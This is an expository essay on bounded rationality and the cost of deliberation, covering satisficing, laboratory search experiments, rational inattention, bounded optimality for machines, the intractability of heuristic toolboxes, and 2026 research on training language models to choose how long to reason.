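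Thorstad proposes assessing an act separately from the deliberation behind it. He imagines a traveller who wants a hotel room that costs under $150, is within five miles of her conference, and has at least three stars and a continental breakfast. She passes up an excellent $100 room six miles away and books a barely satisfactory one at the top of her price range. Simon would call the booking rational because it resulted from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad calls it irrational because she had more reason to book the other room, but he allows that satisficing may have been the best way for her to decide, given the effort that deciding takes. Similarly, a person who takes Lipman's $100 when the number isn't prime makes the worse choice, though she may have been right not to calculate.

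People then don't need to solve all the levels together. Each level has its own question, and people face only the levels at which they can deliberate, which may be just the first few. But Thorstad keeps a maximizing standard at every level. The traveller's method was rational only if no other method had a higher expected utility, and she may be unable to check that. Thorstad can accept this because he is proposing a standard for judging decisions, which needn't be a method for making them. Gigerenzer and Todd's objection to optimization as a method is compatible with his view.

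### Two laboratory tests of search

Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Information Acquisition*, tested whether people search as the optimizing model predicts. They gave 129 Harvard students ten small investment games. In one game, a student could take a sure $1, or pay $1 each time to learn whether a risky project would pay off. One project had a 9 percent chance of paying $21, and another had a 76 percent chance of paying $10.

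The optimal strategy uses a reservation value for each project, much like the car buyer's reservation price. For a project that pays V with probability p, when a look costs c, the reservation value is V − c/p. This is $9.89 for the long shot and $8.68 for the safer bet, so the student should investigate the long shot first. In the researchers' rival model, directed cognition, people treat each look as their last. The expected gain from one look is 0.09 × $20 − $1, or 80 cents, for the long shot and 0.76 × $9 − $1, or $5.84, for the safer bet, so a short-sighted student starts with the safer bet.

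In the five games where the two models disagreed, 34 percent of first moves followed optimal search and 63 percent followed directed cognition, but the final outcomes did not distinguish the models. In the game above, the optimal order earns $7.11 on average and the short-sighted order $7.03. Baumol and Quandt could fairly say that the students were right not to work out the better order for an extra 8 cents.

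The other experiment in the paper comes closer to Gigerenzer and Todd's objection. In each round, students chose one of eight goods, each with ten attributes worth a positive or negative number of cents. They could see one attribute of each good and uncover the other 72 values one at a time. In some rounds they had between 10 and 49 seconds, and in others they could divide 25 minutes among as many rounds as they liked.

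Without limits on time or memory, this problem is trivial, because one can uncover everything, add up each row and take the largest total. With a limit, the best search plan depends on 17 quantities: the expected value of each good, the remaining uncertainty about each, and the time left. The researchers judged that computing this plan would overwhelm a modern supercomputer. In this case, finding the constrained optimum does take far more computation than finding the unconstrained one.

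Directed cognition replaces the 17-variable problem with eight separate problems of two variables each. The researchers estimate that it achieves at least 91 percent of the payoff of perfect search in the timed rounds, and it predicted the overall pattern of what students looked at. This supports simple methods but not satisficing in particular, since a student who follows directed cognition still weighs the benefit and cost of every possible look. Gabaix and colleagues admit that treating this weighing as free is unrealistic, but they followed Conlisk's advice and cut off the regress by assumption.

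Satisficing did better in Caplin, Dean and Martin's *Search and Satisficing* (2011). They asked New York University students to pick the largest dollar amount from a list of 10, 20 or 40, each written in words as a string of additions and subtractions. In the plain version, 22 students with no time limit missed the largest amount 38 percent of the time and gave up an average of $3.12 a round. With 40 options of seven operations each, they missed it 65 percent of the time.

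In the main version, with 76 students, the computer paid each student for whichever option was selected at a random moment within two minutes. Students therefore had reason to keep the best amount found so far selected, and their changes of selection recorded their search. For almost 70 percent of the students, over 90 percent of these changes were to larger amounts, as expected if students worked out one option at a time. The researchers set aside eight students who didn't clearly search this way. Most of the others stopped early if, and only if, they had found an amount above a fixed level.

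Optimal search also predicts a threshold, but an optimizing student's threshold should have fallen over time, because later improvements were less likely to count toward payment. The researchers found no sign of this. Students also held out for more when there were more options. The equation for the car buyer's reservation price contains no term for the number of dealers, so a longer list alone shouldn't have made them more demanding. Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students used a rule of thumb that works adequately in many settings, as Simon had proposed. Incentives had some effect, since thresholds seem to have been lower in this version than in the plain one.

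In an eye-tracking study of choices under time pressure, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) found that participants were good at picking the best of the items they had looked at. Participants decided when to stop searching using a rule that combined features of optimal search and satisficing.

### Paying for attention

Many economists now study the effort of thinking through models of rational inattention, in which an agent decides how much information to take in by weighing the effort required against the better decisions it allows. They can test such a model without knowing how much effort attention takes. Suppose someone studies a question worth $1 closely and an equally hard question worth $100 carelessly. If she had studied the $100 question closely and the $1 question carelessly, she would have used the same total attention and won more on average, so she can't have been allocating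 her attention optimally.

A more surprising prediction is that a promise of free information later can make people buy more now. Suppose a bettor must choose between two answers, and each clue points to the right one 70 percent of the time. If the answers start out equally likely, one clue raises her chance of being right from 50 to 70 percent. A second adds nothing, because she has to guess when the two disagree, so she shouldn't buy a clue if a free one is coming. If one answer starts at 80 percent, it takes two clues against it to change her mind. Having both clues raises her chance of being right to 82.6 percent, so the one she buys is worth something only because the free one will follow.

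In *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, a 2023 laboratory study, the promise of free information led participants to buy more information when one answer started out more likely and less when both were equally likely. This is evidence that people respond to the value of information in the right direction, at least in a small world, but it doesn't show that they buy the right amount.

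In Conlisk's terms, rational inattention stops at F(P). The agent uses resources to get information, but deciding how much to get uses none, and in the usual models neither does interpreting it by Bayes' rule. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu 2026) examines this interpretation step. An investor who knows exactly how a company's accounts, managers and auditors produce its financial report has all the information he needs to judge what the report implies. Like Lipman's agent with her 500-digit number, he still has to work it out.

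Liu proves, under standard assumptions in computer science, that no efficient method always finds the best action in such problems unless one action is best whatever the truth is. This holds even if the report can take only two forms. Nor can any efficient method give the investor a guarantee that covers every possible report and is better than the one he could get by ignoring the report. These results concern a single method that has to handle every way of producing a report, so many particular reports may still be easy to interpret. Liu also shows that the investor can achieve a weaker goal if the number of possible reports is limited. He can simulate the process many times, estimate the odds from the results, and very probably find a policy that is close to the best on average.

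## An artificial agent deciding how long to compute

In his 2004 essay, Gigerenzer imagines a company that wants to build a robot to catch high balls, as baseball and cricket players do. One team of engineers wants to program it with the equations of a ball's flight. The robot would measure the ball's starting point, speed, angle and spin, and the wind at each point of its path, and then calculate where it will land. Some of the engineers object that the ball stays in the air for only a few seconds, so the robot would still be measuring when it came down. They write a formula for making the best use of the limited time. Their colleagues reply that this formula is even more complex than the first, so the robot would take even longer to calculate.

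Another team studies how people catch. An experienced player fixes her eyes on the ball, starts running, and adjusts her speed to keep the angle of her gaze constant. Suppose the ball is 20 metres above her eyes and 20 metres away along the ground, so she looks up at 45 degrees. If she holds that angle, the ball will be 5 metres away when it is 5 metres above her eyes, and it will reach her as it falls to eye level. She doesn't need to measure wind or spin, because the ball's position already reflects them. Pilots learn the same rule to avoid collisions. If an approaching plane stays beside the same scratch on the windshield, the two planes are on course to collide, and the pilot should dive away.

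The comparison is a little unfair to the second robot. The engineers give the third robot a finished rule, which took experiments on human players to find, but they expect the second to work out the best use of its time while the ball is in the air. They could have done this calculation in advance too. Much of the debate about artificial agents is about whether to calculate during a decision or beforehand.

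### What one more step of thought is worth

An agent that decides how long to think needs to know the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in its decision from one more step of thought, minus the loss from taking that step. Suppose it can take action A, which is worth 10, or action B, which is worth 14 with probability 1/4 and 6 otherwise. B is worth 8 on average, so without further thought the agent takes A. If it first calculates what B is worth, it will switch to B a quarter of the time and get 14, and otherwise take A and get 10. This raises its average result from 10 to 11, so the calculation is worthwhile if the loss from doing it is less than 1.

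The agent could work this out only because it already had the probabilities. If the true chance that B is worth 14 is 1 in 20, the calculation improves the average result by only 0.2. Since calculating also takes 0.6 off the result, the agent ends up 0.4 worse off on average. Darwin had the same problem with the consequences missing from his list. An artificial agent may be better placed than Darwin, because it can face the same kind of choice thousands of times and record how often B turned out to be better. But it sometimes has to calculate B's value even when this doesn't look worthwhile, or it will never get the data to correct a pessimistic guess.

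Estimating the value of a computation also takes time. The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian made this objection in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), four years before Gigerenzer and Todd. They were discussing an ideal that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1971 as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". An agent that meets this ideal picks the best possible sequence of computations for each decision, which they pointed out is often harder than making the decision itself. Rough versions work in practice, such as rules that limit how far ahead a chess program looks, but Russell and Subramanian saw no reason to think that these were optimal.

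### Choosing the program in advance

Russell and Subramanian kept optimization but applied it to something else. They proposed that a designer should look for the best program a machine can run, and leave the machine to run it. If M is the machine, L_M the set of programs it can run, and E the set of environments it may face, the best program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L_M

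where V is the average utility that M obtains by running l, weighted by how likely each environment is, and "argmax" means the program for which V is highest. An agent that runs this program has bounded optimality.

V includes the effects of delay. A chess program that searched every line to the end of the game would find perfect moves but score badly, because it would lose on time. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected score in tournament play, though Russell and Subramanian did not identify which one.

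The choice between A and B shows how this approach handles thinking about thinking. Suppose that in half of the agent's decisions B has the odds given above, and in the other half B is certainly worth 6. Calculating B's value costs 0.6. The agent can also make a quick estimate that tells it which kind of decision it faces. A designer can compare three programs by their average results:

| Program | If the estimate costs 0.1 | If the estimate costs 0.3 |
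|---|---|---|
| Always take A | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Always calculate B's value | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Estimate first, then calculate only if it can help | 10.1 | 9.9 |

Deliberating about whether to deliberate is worthwhile only if estimating the benefit of further deliberation takes little computation. The agent avoids the regress problem because it never has to decide whether this is so. Its designer compares programs, counting all the computation each one does, at every level, against its performance, and installs the best one.

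Russell and Subramanian worked out the best programs for machines that must act before a deadline. In one example, a machine has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected payoffs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. When a signal comes, the machine must act on its best result so far. The signal is equally likely to come at any moment in the first ten seconds. Running the 7-second procedure alone is worth 0.21 on average, because the signal usually comes before it finishes. Running the 5-second procedure alone is worth 0.25, and so is running all three from fastest to slowest.

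They also simulated a mail sorter that has to read each zip code before the next letter arrives. The designer could choose from 40 neural networks, with slower ones reading more accurately. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7 percent better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became less regular. The sorter runs the networks in sequence until the next letter arrives, without ever calculating whether another second of reading would be worthwhile.

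This answers Gigerenzer and Todd's complaint that an optimizer must repeat its calculation at every step, but not their complaint about the knowledge it needs. The designer must know how fast and how accurate each network is and how the arrival times vary. Russell and Subramanian showed that a machine could learn the procedures and their accuracy from practice, and they put a limit on how far the result would probably fall short of the best program. They left learning run times and deadlines to later work. The designer's time is also limited. Finding the best order for 40 networks is manageable, but nobody can search through all the chess programs that fit in 8 megabytes. *(Ir)rationality in AI*, a survey by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), reports that the computer scientist Shlomo Zilberstein considers bounded optimality hard to achieve in practice. He prefers agents that reason about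 their own reasoning while they run, which brings back the problem of estimating the value of computation.

### The same idea applied to people

The psychologists Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turned bounded optimality into a method for studying human thought. They replace the machine with a brain, B, and the programs with the heuristics, H_B, that this brain can carry out. Singhi, Mohnert and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting*, give the formula as

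h* = argmax E[RR(h, E, B)], over all heuristics h in H_B

RR(h, E, B) = E[u(result)] − E[cost(t_h, ρ)]

where E inside the parentheses is the environment and E before square brackets is an expected value. The term u(result) is how much the person values the outcome of using heuristic h, and the cost is what she gives up by spending mental resources ρ on it for time t_h. The best heuristic has the largest difference between the two.

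Lieder and Griffiths write that bounded optimality is "attainable by its very definition". They are right that some program must attain it, since the definition compares only programs the machine can run. But, as Gigerenzer would object, it doesn't follow that anyone can find that program. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people don't have to solve the formula, because evolution has already produced a good mechanism for most decisions.

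This resembles the economists' as-if defence, but it differs in a way that should matter to Gigerenzer. Lieder and Griffiths calculate which heuristic would be best and then propose that people really use it. Experimenters can test this proposal by studying how people think as well as what they choose. But Lieder and Griffiths rely entirely on evolution to explain how people came to have the right heuristic.

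### Who fills the toolbox?

Gigerenzer's own theory raises the same question. He and his colleagues describe the mind as an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics, each suited to certain environments. The gaze rule is useless for choosing a used car, so something must have supplied the right heuristics and matched them to the right tasks. They, too, attribute this to evolution and learning.

*Demons of Ecological Rationality* (Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2017) examines how hard that job is. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019) restates and extends its result. In the 2019 version, an environment is a list of situations, each specifying which events are present or absent and which actions are satisfactory. A toolbox contains decision trees like the one for heart attack patients, and another tree that selects which of them to use. The toolbox's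 ecological rationality is the share of situations in which it picks a satisfactory action. The task is to find a toolbox of limited size whose ecological rationality reaches some minimum.

Rich and colleagues count about 6 × 10^86 possible toolboxes for ten actions and 40 events, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe. Otworowska and colleagues proved that the search for a toolbox is NP-hard, which the count alone doesn't show, since a clever method may skip most of the candidates. If a standard conjecture in computer science is true, any method that solves every case of an NP-hard task needs time that grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. They showed that a fast method for finding toolboxes would also solve a problem already known to be hard, that of picking a limited number of points in a network so that every other point is next to one of them.

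The task stays NP-hard if the standard is lowered to any fixed minimum above zero, even with only two actions or a single heuristic in the toolbox. It also remains intractable if a good toolbox certainly exists, or if the environment changes by only one event, situation or action at a time. A small change in the environment can require a complete rearrangement of the toolbox, so a process that makes one small improvement after another can get stuck with a poor toolbox.

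A later paper, *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020), extended the result to Lieder and Griffiths's resource-rational minds, which are also NP-hard to adapt. The classical expected-utility maximizer is easy to adapt, because evolution would only have to supply one short program that goes through every action and picks the best. But a creature running this program would take far too long to decide anything.

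Rich and colleagues answer several objections in the 2019 paper. One is that evolution is random and may have been lucky. They reply that random search faces much the same limits, and that luck is not an explanation. Someone who sees a coin land tails 100 times in a row should suspect that the coin is biased. Another objection is that people plainly use heuristics successfully. Rich and colleagues accept the examples but note that researchers chose the tasks and the environments, so the examples can't show that heuristics account for thinking in general.

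A stronger objection is that NP-hardness concerns worst cases, which may never occur in nature. Rich and colleagues agree that their result may depend on unusual environments, and they ask toolbox theorists to identify the features of real environments that make adaptation easier. The request is reasonable, particularly since Gigerenzer has used NP-hardness to argue against optimization, and worst cases that count against his opponents would also count against him. Neither side's result is a reason to doubt a particular heuristic that already works, such as the gaze rule.

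### Language models that learn when to reason

In 2026, how long to compute is a practical problem for language models. Many of them write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and they often write thousands of words about an easy question. Each token (a word or part of a word) takes time and costs money.

Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a small model of 1.5 billion parameters to choose how much to reason. The first token of its response determines whether it answers at once, reasons briefly, or reasons at length. It learned to choose through reinforcement learning, in which a training program rewards some responses more than others, on the MATH collection of mathematics problems. On 500 problems it hadn't seen, its responses averaged 2,811 tokens, 41 percent fewer than the original model's 4,796, and its accuracy was 78.2 percent, compared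 with 79.6 percent for the original. On GSM8K, a set of easier problems, it used 76 percent fewer tokens without retraining.

The brief modes were more accurate than the long one, but the model was sending them the easier problems, as it should, so this doesn't mean that reasoning hurts. The small loss of accuracy amounts to seven more wrong answers in 500, with about 142,000 tokens saved for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of tokens and the value of a right answer.

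*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that the length of reasoning matters mainly for questions that a model can sometimes solve, so harder questions don't always deserve more reasoning. The value of computation explains why, since more reasoning can't improve an answer that would be right anyway and is wasted on a question the model can't solve. The paper's training method, CARE, compares several of the model's responses to each question to estimate whether longer or shorter reasoning would help, and rewards length accordingly. It improved accuracy by up to 4 percent and shortened the reasoning by 37 percent.

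In both cases the stopping rule comes from training. Kassenaar and colleagues' model doesn't estimate what another thousand tokens would gain it before choosing a mode, and the mail sorter doesn't calculate the benefit of another second. Training supplies the long run of similar problems that Conlisk thought such learning would need. The work of finding the rule falls to the developers, who need many problems and a way to score the answers. They can also get the rewards wrong. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) warns that too strong a preference for short answers can harm performance on hard tasks.

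Other systems make part of the decision at run time. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) describes "early exit" methods, which stop a model's computation once its confidence meets a set criterion. This is closer to Simon's satisficing than to Stigler's calculation, though whoever sets the criterion still has to decide how much confidence is enough. Some methods train a model to decide both whether to reason and for how long. *When2Think* (2026) found that a model trained this way reasoned more often on harder problems. On two sets of competition problems it reasoned every time, so any savings there had to come from controlling how long it reasoned.

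### Predicting an agent's choices in a new environment

An as-if model can be enough for someone who only wants to predict what one of these agents will do. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe attempts to predict how people choose between pairs of gambles. In a 2015 competition with 90 pairs to learn from, models built on psychological theory mostly beat standard machine learning. With more than 10,000 pairs, a neural network with no psychology built into it beat every existing theory. But Ho and Griffiths warn that a system trained on one kind of decision can do badly on a related kind, because it may not have learned what causes people's choices.

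The ball player shows how this can happen. An equation for the ball's flight predicts where she will end up, as if she had calculated the landing point. It also predicts that she could say where the ball will land if asked while standing still, but Gigerenzer reports that even experienced players consistently underestimate the distance. This error is unsurprising if players use the gaze rule, because they can follow it to the ball without knowing where the ball is going. The rule also correctly predicts that players catch the ball on the run instead of waiting for it at the landing point.

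An as-if model must also describe behaviour that some real process could produce. van Rooij and Kwisthout examined five ways of understanding "as if" and concluded that this requirement holds under all of them. Modellers can build an agent's limits into the optimization problem. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, offer a framework in which an agent's memory and its costs are part of what the model optimizes. Such a model represents the agent's abilities more realistically, but it doesn't show that the agent itself solves the optimization problem.

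The difference would matter to a company that wanted to know how Kassenaar and colleagues' model would respond if tokens became ten times as expensive. The model behaves as if it weighs the cost of reasoning against the benefit, and an agent that actually did so would reason less as soon as it learned the new price. But the model picks its mode from the question alone, so it would probably use as many tokens as before until somebody retrained it.
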